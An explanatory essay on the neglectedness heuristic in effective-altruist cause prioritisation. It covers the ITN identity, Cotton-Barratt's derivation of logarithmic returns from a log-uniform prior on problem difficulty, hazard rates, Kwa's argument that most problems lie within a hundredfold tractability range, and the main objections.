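# The neglectedness heuristic and uncertainty about how hard problems are

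## The heuristic and the formula behind it

The neglectedness heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing which of the world's problems to work on. It favors the problem that has received fewer resources, other things equal. It is used most in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. They apply it to causes as different as malaria, factory farming and research on keeping advanced AI under control. The usual reason for it is that the first money into a field buys the cheapest progress. A less familiar reason applies to problems such as fusion power, where nobody knows even roughly how much work a solution will take. How fast the value of extra work should fall as more work is done can be derived from that ignorance. Much of the disagreement about the heuristic is about whether this derivation fits real problems.

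*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) compares annual deaths from several causes with annual philanthropic and aid spending on them. Tuberculosis kills about 1.2 million people a year and receives about $2 billion. Lead exposure kills about 900,000 on the same set of estimates (newer ones run above 1.5 million) and receives $10–15 million. The harms are of similar size, but the spending differs by a factor of more than 100. A donor who follows the heuristic therefore gives the next dollar to reducing lead exposure. At least one large funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has done so. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that it launched a fund against lead exposure in 2024. The fund paid out $42 million in its first year, which more than tripled the previous rate of philanthropic spending on the problem.

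Oehlsen cautions that comparing spending does not show how hard it is to make progress on each problem. For lead, there was separate evidence from Bangladesh, where lead chromate was a common way to brighten turmeric. Researchers tested samples in markets, the government fined offenders, and the share of contaminated samples fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021. Donors rarely have such direct evidence, least of all for research. They usually do have a rough figure for spending, and must judge how much they can infer from it.

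### Three ratios that cancel

The usual way to make the heuristic precise is the ITN framework, which ranks problems by importance times tractability times neglectedness. The most explicit version is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*; 80,000 Hours is an organisation that advises people on careers, and it calls the first two factors "scale" and "solvability". *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the framework, writes the three definitions out as ratios:

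- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three ratios cancels the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources, leaving the good done per extra person or dollar. Some critics call the ratios redundant because this result is what a donor wants to know in the first place. The practical defence is that nobody can observe the good done per extra dollar for, say, a campaign to change a law, but people can at least guess separately at how bad the problem is, how much doubling the effort would achieve and how much money already goes to it.

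The same thing in symbols is short. Let R be the resources going to a problem, u(R) the total good they do, and u_total the good that a complete solution would do. The slope of the curve, u′(R), is the marginal return: the expected good done by one more unit of resources, given what is already there. One extra dollar solves a share u′(R)/u_total of the problem, and it raises resources by a proportion 1/R. Dividing the first by the second gives tractability, so that:

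- Importance = u_total
- Tractability = R·u′(R)/u_total
- Neglectedness = 1/R

The product is u′(R), whatever the shape of u.

80,000 Hours scores each factor in the framework on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference, then adds the scores. A problem with $10 million of direct annual spending gets 8 points for neglectedness, and one with $1 billion gets 4. When two problems' totals differ by 4 points, its staff are reasonably confident that the higher-scoring one is better to work on. A hundredfold difference in spending is therefore enough for that confidence if the other two scores are equal.

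R can also refer to either annual or total spending. The scoring table uses annual spending, which suits bednets because a net wears out after about two years and has to be replaced. For a malaria vaccine, which needs inventing only once, 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* notes that the relevant quantity is all the money ever spent on the research. A young field and an old one can have the same annual budget but very different totals, so the two measures can rank problems differently.

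### The identity and the claim

The ITN formula is an identity because its ratios cancel, so it holds whether extra money does less and less good or more and more. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in the talk *Prospecting for Gold*, calls the factorisation "mathematically trivial" and defends it only as easier to interpret and measure. The identity doesn't by itself imply that extra money does more good on neglected problems. If R is a hundred times smaller, the third factor is a hundred times larger, but the second factor also contains R and may be a hundred times smaller.

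Take two problems of equal importance, one with $10 million behind it and the other with $1 billion, and suppose that both follow the same returns curve. How much better the next dollar does on the neglected one depends entirely on the curve:

| Total benefit grows in proportion to | Tractability of the crowded problem, relative to the neglected one | Good done by a dollar on the neglected problem, relative to the crowded one |
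|---|---|---|
| R² (increasing returns) | 10,000 times | 1/100 |
| R (constant returns) | 100 times | the same |
| √R (mildly diminishing returns) | 10 times | 10 times |
| log R (logarithmic returns) | the same | 100 times |

The formula holds in every row, and in the first it ranks the crowded problem higher. The case in the second row is less unusual than it may look. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, gives the example of a pile of rubbish in a back yard. The cost of having it hauled away is roughly proportional to the amount, and the work already done doesn't change the cost of the next load, so neglectedness is irrelevant.

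The heuristic holds at full strength only in the last row, where a problem with a hundredth of the resources has a hundred times the marginal return. Returns in that row are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total resources brings the same benefit, so the marginal return is inversely proportional to resources. A donor can infer the marginal return from the budget in this way only if tractability does not fall as neglectedness rises. If tractability falls somewhat, as in the third row, the heuristic still identifies the right problem but exaggerates its advantage. If tractability falls in proportion to resources, the more neglected problem has no advantage.

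Real problems have different curves, so the claim has to hold between problems as well as over the history of a single one, which is more demanding than the table suggests. 80,000 Hours itself raises the case of ageing, which causes almost two thirds of ill health worldwide. Only a tiny number of institutes work on its physical causes, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard, so low spending and low tractability have a common cause in this case.

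### Why tractability might hold steady

The most familiar argument for this claim is that people take the best opportunities first, so later money goes to worse ones. For example, 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved lives for about $300 each in 2025 dollars. Others, such as the vaccine alliance Gavi, have since funded most of those opportunities, and today's cheapest life-saving programmes cost around $3,000 per life saved.

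This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but a weaker reason to expect logarithmic ones. Picking the low fruit first is also compatible with the √R row and with many other curves, including some on which returns fall faster than they do on the logarithmic curve. The argument works best for problems that consist of many separate opportunities, such as villages that need nets. Someone trying to prove a theorem has no similar set of easy opportunities to take first. The theorem is either proved or not, and most of the effort along the way produces nothing of value by itself.

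Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford, gave a different argument for problems of this second sort in 2014. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* starts with the simplifying assumption that a problem has a difficulty, D, such that D resources solve it completely and anything less achieves nothing. If we knew D, the returns curve would be a single step. But Cotton-Barratt wrote that we do not know D even to an order of magnitude for problems like building an economical fusion reactor or resolving the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but anyone could estimate its cost fairly well.

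A prior is the set of probabilities a person assigns before seeing the evidence. Someone with no idea of a problem's scale might assign equal probability to every doubling of D between the lowest and highest plausible values, which is called a log-uniform prior. Within that range, each doubling of total spending adds the same chance of success, so the chance added by one more dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. This gives the last row of the table without assuming that the easiest work is done first. The logarithm describes what a person should expect beforehand, although the actual success still comes all at once when spending reaches D.

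The argument is attractive because it requires so little knowledge. A donor can apply it to fusion without having a theory of fusion. This also makes it fragile, because anything the donor does know about the problem's difficulty is a reason to depart from it.

### Where the heuristic came from

The heuristic is older than the argument from difficulty and grew out of philanthropy. GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, began a project called GiveWell Labs to look beyond the proven health programmes it was known for. Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, reported that the project had spent the preceding months mainly on choosing causes. Open Philanthropy's *Strategic Cause Selection*, from the same year, set out the working hypothesis that philanthropists think least carefully about which cause to pick, though that choice probably accounts for most of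 the variation in how much good they do. In 2013 GiveWell wrote of weighing an issue's importance, tractability and "room for more funding", an early form of the three factors.

80,000 Hours credits GiveWell Labs, which became Open Philanthropy and later Coefficient Giving, with creating the framework. 80,000 Hours developed the quantitative version with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford that has since closed. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* records the switch from a qualitative score for solvability to the percentage of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve. Under the older scoring, "tractable" could mean roughly "there are promising things to do". Under the new one, the three factors multiply to a definite quantity, and we can ask whether solvability stays constant when neglectedness changes.

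Cotton-Barratt presented the work on unknown difficulty at a conference in Oxford in July 2014 and wrote it up in a series of posts, which *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* collects. In a post on cause selection, Cotton-Barratt proposes that working on a cause is often like working on a problem of unknown difficulty, but excludes things like bednets, whose cost-effectiveness is approximately known. In another, Cotton-Barratt argues that if a field contains many problems whose difficulties spread over several orders of magnitude, its actual returns will be roughly logarithmic, as well as its expected returns. By 2016 Cotton-Barratt preferred the word "uncrowdedness", because people also say "neglected" when they mean that a problem deserves more than it gets. The ambiguity persists, and it makes the heuristic look more reliable than it is, because a problem that deserves more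 money is by definition a good place to put some.

### Who disagrees, and about what

Cotton-Barratt and 80,000 Hours both take logarithmic returns as a sensible default. As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours tells readers that if two problems are similar in scale and one receives ten times the resources, progress on it will be roughly ten times harder. Kwa goes further, claiming that most problems anyone seriously considers are within a factor of 100 of one another in tractability.

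One person replying to Kwa accepts the logarithmic model only as a way to express ignorance about a problem, and would drop it when the problem's structure is clear. For example, when COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but it was obvious that increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would not be enough to make one and distribute it to billions of people.

Another criticism is that low spending on a problem may not be good evidence that it deserves more money. 80,000 Hours grants that neglect is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, and thinks they often do, but sceptics suspect that the reasons are frequently good. Low spending is also weaker evidence the more other funders share a donor's values, because they are then more likely to have already moved their money to where it does the most good.

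*Against neglectedness* objects to the weight the framework gives the factor. *Neglectedness is overrated* criticizes the general habit of favouring neglected problems, and urges effective altruists to support large mainstream movements, where extra help could speed up change that is already under way. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* finds a similar view on the political left, that a movement's size is a reason to join it because only large numbers can shift the balance of power. People who think this way are in effect assuming that the first row of the table applies.

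Coefficient Giving, the funder that introduced the heuristic, still prefers neglected causes, all else equal, and says the first dollars into a truly neglected field can be especially effective. But it now gives significantly more weight to a problem's importance than it did a decade ago, and it will enter a crowded field if the problem is big enough.

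## The case for it: unknown difficulty and returns of one over resources

The heuristic holds at full strength only if returns are logarithmic. For a problem that is one hard question rather than many small jobs, the case for logarithmic returns is Cotton-Barratt's argument from our ignorance of how hard the problem is. It starts from the threshold D already described, below which spending achieves nothing. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a 2024 essay that derives the same result, illustrates this with Fermat's last theorem. Ninety-nine steps of a hundred-step proof are worth far less than all hundred, and Fermat couldn't have known whether the proof needed another six months of work or more than three centuries.

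The argument requires both a threshold and, as with Fermat's problem, that nobody knows the scale of D. A railway has a threshold, since it is nearly useless when half-built, but engineers can estimate its cost to within a factor of two or three, so its backers know roughly how much they must spend to finish it.

### Putting ignorance into numbers

Cotton-Barratt's rough test is that we are ignorant enough if there is no amount X for which we give D more than a 30% probability of lying between X and 10X. The 30% threshold is adjustable but already strict, because three consecutive tenfold ranges can then hold at most 90% of the probability. Anyone who passes the test must therefore spread their belief over more than a factor of 1,000.

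We can draw that belief as a curve, with difficulty on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Cotton-Barratt expects the curve to be smooth, because we are too uncertain to have sharp opinions. It will probably have a single peak, unless we have several distinct ideas about how someone might do the task. It must also be broad, because a narrow curve would fail the test. A broad curve like this is roughly flat over most of its width, so Cotton-Barratt replaces it with a flat box, called the log-uniform prior. The box runs from x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, to y, the most that could plausibly be necessary. Cotton-Barratt says this prior is never exactly true, but in the example drawn in the post, it is never out by much more than a factor of 2 over the central range.

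The argument depends heavily on using the logarithmic scale. Suppose x is 1 and y is 1,000,000, in any unit of effort. A belief spread evenly over the ordinary scale would put 90% of the probability on D being above 100,000, which is a confident opinion about the order of magnitude. It would also give every unit of effort the same one-in-a-million chance of success, so at the outset the first unit would look no better than the last. On the logarithmic scale, each of the six tenfold ranges gets a sixth of the probability, about 17%, which comfortably passes the test.

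### Deriving one over z

The rest is arithmetic. On the logarithmic scale the box has width w = ln y − ln x, which is the same as ln(y/x). The total probability is 1, so the height of the box is 1/w. Once we have spent z resources, we have covered the part of the box between ln x and ln z, and the chance of having solved the problem by then is the share covered:

- Chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

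In the example, w is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. The chance of success is 4.6/13.8, or one third, by z = 100 and one half by z = 1,000. Every doubling of z adds ln 2/13.8, or about 5 percentage points, whether z goes from 100 to 200 or from 100,000 to 200,000.

The second of those doublings costs a thousand times as much as the first, so each unit in it must contribute a thousandth as much. To get the chance from a single unit, differentiate the formula. The slope of ln z is 1/z, and w is a constant, so:

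- Chance that the next unit after z solves the problem, judged at the outset = 1/(zw)

At z = 100 this is 1/(100 × 13.8), or about 0.00072. At z = 100,000 it is 0.00000072. So the "one over resources" in the heuristic comes from the slope of the logarithm. Under this prior, equal percentage increases are equally likely to succeed, and adding one unit is a 1% increase at 100 but a 0.001% increase at 100,000.

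### After the work has failed

The figure of 1/(zw) is a forecast from before the work began. A donor looking at an unsolved problem also knows that z resources have not been enough to solve it, so D must be larger than z. Cotton-Barratt therefore cuts off the part of the box below z and scales up the rest so that its total probability is 1 again.

The chance that the problem would survive this long was 1 − ln(z/x)/ln(y/x), which simplifies to ln(y/z)/ln(y/x). Dividing 1/(zw) by it gives the hazard rate, meaning the chance that the next unit succeeds given that everything so far has failed:

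- Hazard rate at z = 1 / (z · ln(y/z))

The lower bound x has dropped out because, once a field has ruled out the easy possibilities, it doesn't matter how easy anyone once thought the problem might be. The upper bound still matters, but only through its logarithm.

| Resources spent (z) | Chance of success by this point, judged at the outset | Chance from the next unit, judged at the outset | Hazard rate, after failure up to z |
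|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 0.0072 | 0.0087 |
| 100 | 33% | 0.00072 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.000072 | 0.00014 |
| 10,000 | 67% | 0.0000072 | 0.000022 |
| 100,000 | 83% | 0.00000072 | 0.0000043 |
| 368,000 | 93% | 0.00000020 | 0.0000027 |
| 900,000 | 99% | 0.00000008 | 0.000011 |

Between z = 100 and z = 100,000, the resources spent rise a thousandfold, but the hazard rate falls only 250-fold. Failure is evidence that the problem is hard, but it also rules out most of the levels of difficulty the problem could have had. Four tenfold ranges remain possible at z = 100 and only one at z = 100,000, so the next doubling of resources has about a 7.5% chance of success in the first case and 30% in the second.

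In the ITN framework, the older problem is a thousand times less neglected and four times more tractable. A donor choosing between two unsolved problems with this same prior should still prefer the one that has received 100 units, by a factor of 250. Scoring them on neglectedness alone would overstate the advantage fourfold, an error that is small next to the advantage itself and, I'd guess, smaller than the error in most estimates of what a field has spent.

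### The top of the box

The hazard rate falls at first but later rises, because its denominator, z · ln(y/z), grows until z reaches y/e (e is about 2.718) and then shrinks. In the example, the turning point is at about 368,000 units. By 900,000 the hazard rate is about four times its minimum and higher than it was at 100,000. The example allows no difficulty above 1,000,000, so a problem still unsolved after 900,000 units must be solved within the next 100,000.

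One over resources is therefore an approximation that works in the lower and middle parts of the box and fails near the top. At the outset there was only a 7% chance (1/w) that the problem would remain unsolved past y/e, where the hazard rate starts to rise. The rise also disappears if we start with more than about a 7% probability that the problem is impossible or harder than y. In that case the hazard rate falls all the way to the top of the box. A power-law belief with no upper limit, which Cotton-Barratt also considers, gives a hazard rate exactly proportional to 1/z. So researchers who have spent a great deal without success shouldn't take much encouragement from the rise unless they have an independent reason to believe that y would be enough.

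### Why a best guess is not enough

A contribution is also worth less when the box is wider. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* considers a group that raises total effort from z₀ to z₁. Judged at the outset, the group's chance of making the difference is ln(z₁/z₀)/ln(y/x), where ln(y/x) is the width of the box.

Suppose a group plans to double the effort on the example problem from 1,000 units to 2,000, and its best guess is that D is 1,500. If it treats that guess as a fact, it will conclude that its work is certain to solve the problem. With the box, the chance is 5% at the outset, or 10% once the first 1,000 units have failed. A group whose best guess is 3,000 would make the opposite mistake and conclude that its work is worthless, when it has the same 10% chance.

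Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), which grew out of a note by Cotton-Barratt, reaches a related result with a newer model in which effort changes the odds of success by a fixed proportion. In this model, for a given average chance of success, the less sure we are of the underlying chance, the less we should expect extra effort to change it.

### From chance to value

To compare problems, a donor needs to know what a chance of solving each one is worth. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) starts by observing that a solution usually brings benefits over time, and that if we don't do the work now, someone will probably do it later. Extra research therefore mostly brings the solution forward.

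The simplest version has a single funder who pays for all the work on a problem. The funder can spend one more dollar on research this year, or invest the dollar and spend it on the same research next year. Either way, the total amount of research is the same by the end of next year, so everything after that cancels. What remains is a choice between two benefits:

- Research now adds a chance, a, of having the solution a year earlier. If a year of the solution is worth B, this is worth aB.
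- Waiting earns a year's interest, i.

Cotton-Barratt writes the chance as a = k/z, where k is a constant that reflects how hard the problem seems. (k is 1/ln(y/z) in the box, after failure up to z.) The benefit of research now is therefore kB/z, where B, 1/z and k match the three factors of the ITN framework, scale, neglectedness and tractability, respectively.

Cotton-Barratt did not set out to reproduce the framework, and takes the match as some evidence that the framework is robust. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ITN identity holds for any returns curve. Neglected problems are favored here because k is roughly constant, which follows from the log-uniform prior. The derivation is more useful for defining tractability in a way that people can estimate. For small k, doubling the effort has about a 0.7k chance of solving the problem. The derivation also makes clear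 that the resources to count are everything spent so far (z), not the annual budget.

### When to stop

The funder should keep adding research until the next dollar does no more good than the interest it would earn. That happens when kB/z = i, or:

- z = kB/i

Cotton-Barratt takes a real interest rate of 3% and sets k at 1/15, which means roughly even odds of a solution by the time total research has grown a thousandfold. Total spending to date should then be about twice the annual benefit of a solution. If the chance of success is instead two-thirds by the time total research has grown a hundredfold, Cotton-Barratt puts the right total at about four times the annual benefit, though the formula gives closer to five.

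In the running example, let one unit be $1 million. With $100 million already spent, the next dollar is worth spending now if a solution would bring more than about $28 million a year. With $100 billion spent, the solution would have to bring about $6.9 billion a year, again about 250 times as much.

A funder who follows the rule will sometimes have to wait, but may not have to give up. If B grows at the interest rate, as it might for a discovery that makes the whole economy more productive, the right total grows at that rate too. Annual spending should then be about kB, or a fifteenth of the annual benefit in Cotton-Barratt's first case.

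The rule assumes that the funder can freely move research from one year to the next, which is less true of researchers than of money. It also assumes that the value of doing extra research at different times has a single peak, so that comparing this year with next year is enough. The second assumption can fail near the top of the box. Suppose $200 billion has gone into the example problem without success, and a solution would be worth $9.6 billion a year. The next dollar falls just short of breaking even, so under the rule the funder should wait. But solving the problem would cost another $297 billion on average, and a year's interest on that is $8.9 billion, less than the benefit lost by a year's delay. If the funder could do the work quickly, it would do better to continue until the problem is solved.

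A single funder is a reasonable model for a specialised problem, or for asking what society as a whole should spend. A donor who is one of many also has to consider what the others will do.

### The conditions

Cotton-Barratt intends the argument for one-off problems, which we only need to solve once and can't easily compare with tasks of known difficulty. Research questions are the central case, and political campaigns for a systemic change may be another. This excludes bednets and laptops, and also some intellectual work, such as proofreading a new book. We can estimate that effort quite well from other books, and more accurately for a long book than for a single page because the variation averages out. Splitting a research question into parts doesn't usually make it predictable, because one part may contain nearly all of the difficulty.

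The step from 1/(zw) to the hazard rate requires that we would have recognised success. Success is easy to recognise for the Goldbach conjecture, since mathematicians can check a proof. It is harder to recognise for another of Cotton-Barratt's examples, writing down a concrete description of our values. Someone might already have written a good one without anyone being able to tell, so the absence of an agreed answer doesn't show that D is larger than z.

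That step also assumes that we know almost nothing about the problem except that past work hasn't solved it, and often we know more. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of fusion, where an extra $100 today almost certainly won't produce a working reactor today. The reply is that the extra money still matters because it brings later work forward, so its value depends little on the chance of success on the day we spend it. This seems right for a field that will continue anyway, but then the hazard rate at today's z can be a poor guide to the value of a dollar spent today.

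The formula is less accurate when a problem's difficulty has known limits. Suppose that a problem needs a discovery of unknown difficulty, followed by a routine stage that takes 1,000 units. If the discovery has the same prior as before, the first 1,000 units have no chance of solving the problem. The doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 has a 50% chance, ten times the usual figure, because there is a 50% chance that the discovery needs less than 1,000 units. A donor who applied the formula at z = 100 would think the problem highly neglected, even though the next unit could not solve it. The COVID-19 vaccine was a problem of this kind.

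A known ceiling on difficulty has the opposite effect. If a slow but certain method would solve the problem with 100,000 units of effort, the only uncertainty is whether a quicker one exists. Returns are roughly logarithmic at first, but the one-sixth of the probability that lay above 100,000 is now concentrated at 100,000, so the last units of effort become very valuable.

The formulas also assume that the problem is solvable. A reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked how long to practise a levitation spell from Harry Potter before expecting it to work. Cotton-Barratt answered that if a task has probability p of being possible, the value of working on it is p times what it would otherwise be. Each failure lowers p, so the estimate has to be kept current. If p starts at 50% in the running example, it is 40% after 100 failed units and 14% after 100,000. Between those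 points, the chance of success from the next unit then falls 700-fold instead of 250-fold, which is closer to the 1,000-fold fall that one over resources would give.

In *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, Cotton-Barratt asks for a related condition, that a solution be at least plausible in the next decade or two. Colonising the stars fails this condition. We have not yet reached the range of spending where success is plausible, so we can't infer anything about the value of the next dollar from the fact that spending is low.

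Finally, the model treats resources as interchangeable, so z is a single number, but in practice someone has to add up money, paid researchers and people working in their spare time. The same post recommends counting a fraction of any work that helps by accident, and weighting for talent, since doubling a field's budget doesn't bring in twice as many equally good people. These adjustments can be large. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt found annual spending of $1.5 billion but used $5 billion to allow for inputs other than money.

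The total effort spent on a problem, even if measured perfectly, doesn't show how people used it. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models a solver who can use resources to come up with new approaches, some of which could never work. When an approach fails, the solver can't tell whether it was a bad idea or the problem is just hard. The best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones, whereas a solver who knew the difficulty would never go back. A solver who spends 100 units on one approach therefore learns different things about what to do next than one who spends ten units on each of ten approaches, although z is 100 in both cases. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that resources differ and that luck plays a part, but expects that including these factors would not change the results much. In Wu's model, they affect where the next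 unit of effort should go, even between two fields that have spent the same amount.

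## The stronger claim that most problems are about equally tractable

The argument from unknown difficulty is about what happens to a single problem as it receives more money. Some people extend it to comparisons between problems. They say that if nobody knows how hard either of two problems is, the two are probably about equally tractable, so a donor can choose between them mostly on scale and neglectedness.

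80,000 Hours finds that solvability, its name for tractability, is typically the hardest factor to score because it means anticipating the future. Its scoring tables allow problems to differ by a factor of 100 million in scale, 1 million in neglectedness and 10,000 in solvability. On the solvability table, doubling the effort solves anywhere from 0.01% of a problem to all of it. If most real problems are about equally tractable, they occupy only a small part of that range, and mistakes in scoring solvability can't do much damage.

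### What tractability is made of

In Cotton-Barratt's model k plays the role of tractability, and for a problem that we are sure is solvable it is 1/ln(y/z). Cotton-Barratt extends this to less certain cases by writing k as a product, k = p × 1/ln(y/z) × θ:

- p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y.
- 1/ln(y/z) reflects how long we may have to wait.
- θ (theta) corrects for departures from the box model, and mainly expresses whether success is at all plausible at the current scale of effort.

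Our ignorance about the amount of work remaining enters through the middle term, where the logarithm compresses it:

| Most the problem could need, relative to spending so far (y/z) | 1/ln(y/z) | Chance that the next doubling solves it, if p and θ are both 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.217 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.145 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.109 | 7.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.072 | 5% |

From the top row to the bottom, y/z rises 10,000-fold but the middle term falls only threefold.

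Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with a rough estimate for fusion. He supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time we have spent 100 times today's resources. (This version of the model assumes steadily growing funding from others, so annual spending replaces z.) An extra dollar then produces about $22 of benefit. If reaching the same 50% chance would take a million times today's resources, an extra dollar still produces about $7. But if 100 times today's resources would give only a 5% chance of success, the benefit drops to about $2. Dividing p by ten therefore lowers the estimate more than multiplying the resources fusion might need by 10,000.

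No logarithm dampens differences in the other two terms, p and θ. A perpetual motion machine is almost certainly impossible, so p is close to zero. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but we know it is hard and nobody will do it soon, so θ is close to zero. Cotton-Barratt's conclusion that tractability may matter less than scale and neglectedness therefore applies only to problems that are plausibly soluble and might turn out to be easy, even if they might also be extremely hard. If two people disagree by a factor of 100 about the tractability of such a problem, they must disagree about more than how much work is left. One of them must think the problem is much more likely to be impossible, or that it is out of reach for now.

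### A range of about 100

Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. It begins with a common hedge. One person says that cause A is 300 times larger in scale than cause B, and another replies that A might be 100 times less tractable, which would shrink its advantage to a factor of 3. Differences in scale of 300 times are easy to find, and malaria kills 1,000 times as many people as the nerve disease ALS. But Kwa thinks the claim that A is 100 times less tractable is much stronger than it sounds.

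The argument assumes logarithmic returns and goes as follows:

1. Take as a baseline a problem with a 10% chance of being solved per doubling.
2. A problem ten times less tractable has a 1% chance per doubling, so it needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Most problems that are solvable in theory seem better than this. With 1,000 times the resources, Kwa thinks, humanity would have far more than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars, or of proving the Riemann hypothesis (then still open).
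3. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline has about a 100% chance per doubling, so doubling the resources once would solve it. It is rare to find such an opportunity that also has reasonable scale and neglectedness.
4. Most problems under consideration therefore lie between 1% and 100% per doubling, a range of 100.

The baseline corresponds to one of Cotton-Barratt's boxes. If every doubling has a 10% chance of solving the problem, the chances add up to 100% after ten doublings, so the box above current spending is ten doublings wide and y/z is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That makes k equal to 1/ln(1,024), or 0.144, and multiplying k by ln 2 gives the 10% chance per doubling.

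The top of the range is secure, because no doubling can solve more than the whole problem. The bottom depends on a judgement about what 1,000 times the resources would achieve, and 80,000 Hours allows scores a hundred times lower than that bottom. But those scores are hard to make sense of if returns are logarithmic. At 0.1% per doubling, a 10% chance of solving the problem would take 100 doublings, or about 10³⁰ times the resources, and nobody has a considered opinion about a research field of that size. Someone who gives such a low score probably means that the problem may well be impossible, or that the next doubling comes too early to help. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, which explained the new scoring, gives examples from 1% per doubling for a problem where progress is slow to 10–100% for one where it is easy, which is the same hundredfold range.

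For problems of unknown difficulty, the range of tractability may be even narrower. Cotton-Barratt's test of ignorance allowed at most a 30% chance that the difficulty lies within any tenfold range. A tenfold range contains about 3.3 doublings, so if that probability is spread roughly evenly across them, the next doubling of resources has at most about a 9% chance of solving the problem, slightly below Kwa's baseline. Problems in the upper half of the hundredfold range would then mostly be ones whose difficulty people already know fairly well.

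Problems can be similarly tractable and still be hard. At the baseline, a 50% chance of success takes five doublings of total spending, to 32 times the amount spent so far. Differences within the range can also change which problem is the better choice. A problem that is 20 times better on scale and neglectedness combined could be the worse choice if it is 100 times less tractable. An advantage of more than 100 times outweighs any difference in tractability within the range, and 100 is also the gap at which 80,000 Hours staff become reasonably confident in a ranking.

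### When problems are much less tractable

Kwa accepts that some problems fall far below the range, and gives several reasons why. One is a strong departure from logarithmic returns, as with the pile of rubbish in a back yard. Suppose clearing the pile costs $10,000. After the first dollar, doubling the total clears another 0.01% of the pile. After $5,000, doubling it clears the remaining half. Tractability has risen 5,000-fold, although each dollar removes as much rubbish as before. For problems like this, Kwa would drop the separate score for neglectedness and multiply importance by the share of the problem that a dollar solves. (One reader pointed out that only so many trucks fit in a back yard, so even here returns diminish eventually.)

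A problem may also be impossible, or there may be no known way to start on it. Nobody researches teleportation, partly because the true laws of physics might forbid it. Even if they allow it, current physics offers no way to begin. Kwa quotes Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, who said that nobody there worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, "because we do not have an attack." A teleportation researcher might do best to work in some other part of physics and hope for a new theory that allows teleportation, but this is unlikely to succeed.

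In Cotton-Barratt's terms, an impossible problem has a p of zero, and a problem with no plan of attack has a low θ. The exception for problems without a plan is broad, because disputes about whether a cause is tractable are often about whether anyone has a workable plan. Arithmetic about doublings can't settle those disputes. But given that arithmetic, someone who says that cause A "might be 100 times less tractable" than cause B needs to explain why A has no workable plan, why its returns are far from logarithmic, or why B is unusually easy.

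### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

A reader asked whether Kwa was assuming the conclusion. Kwa replied that the assumption is that tractability doesn't change much with neglectedness, and the conclusion is that it doesn't vary by more than about 100 times between problems. These are separate claims, so the argument isn't circular, but the assumption isn't enough to give the conclusion. A problem on which each doubling of resources adds a 0.0001% chance of success also has logarithmic returns. Only the judgement about 1,000 times the resources rules it out, so the argument depends mostly on that judgement.

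Another reader noted that two problems could have the same importance and marginal return even though one had 1,000 times the resources of the other, in which case their tractability would have to differ by a factor of 1,000. Kwa answered with the log-uniform prior, which does narrow the differences in tractability, since a prior 20 doublings wide gives a third of the tractability of one 7 doublings wide. But this answer works only for a donor who is similarly ignorant about both problems.

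Participants in the discussion under the post also tested the bottom of the range on a smaller case, in which a high-school student has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without solving it. One participant put the chance that another 100 hours would solve it at probably more than 1%, even if the problem looks really hard, because the student might find some trick. Another thought less than 1% was reasonable if the student could get no hints and learn no new material, because the student would probably have used up every available tool. In a later reply, a participant accepted that some problems fall below 1% but asked whether real problems are more like the case where the student can learn new things, and leaned towards thinking they are when a whole academic subfield is working on them. That seems right if the field keeps producing new methods, but doubtful if only a handful of people are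 working on the problem and they keep trying the same ones.

### What people already know

The most effective counterexample in the discussion is the COVID-19 vaccine. At the outset, someone with a log-uniform belief about the funding needed, from $1 million to $200 billion, would have given the doubling from $1 million to $2 million a 6% chance of solving the problem, the same as the doubling from $100 billion to $200 billion. In fact, the second doubling clearly had an appreciable chance and the first did not.

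Early work can be worth more than its direct chance of success suggests if it attracts later spending. The reader who raised the example thought this might often restore roughly logarithmic expected returns. But it was obvious that far more than $2 million would be spent on COVID-19 whatever the early work achieved. A donor at the time would have done better to judge the problem's neglectedness by expected future spending than by what had been spent so far.

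The same reader didn't reject the range, but treated logarithmic returns as "essentially an ignorance prior" except for a smaller class of problems that people solve through many small contributions. Kwa agrees that once we know how much work a solution requires, returns are no longer logarithmic and tractability can differ dramatically between problems. The hundredfold range is therefore a reasonable starting point for comparing two problems that nobody has studied closely, but a poor reason to overrule someone who has studied one of them.

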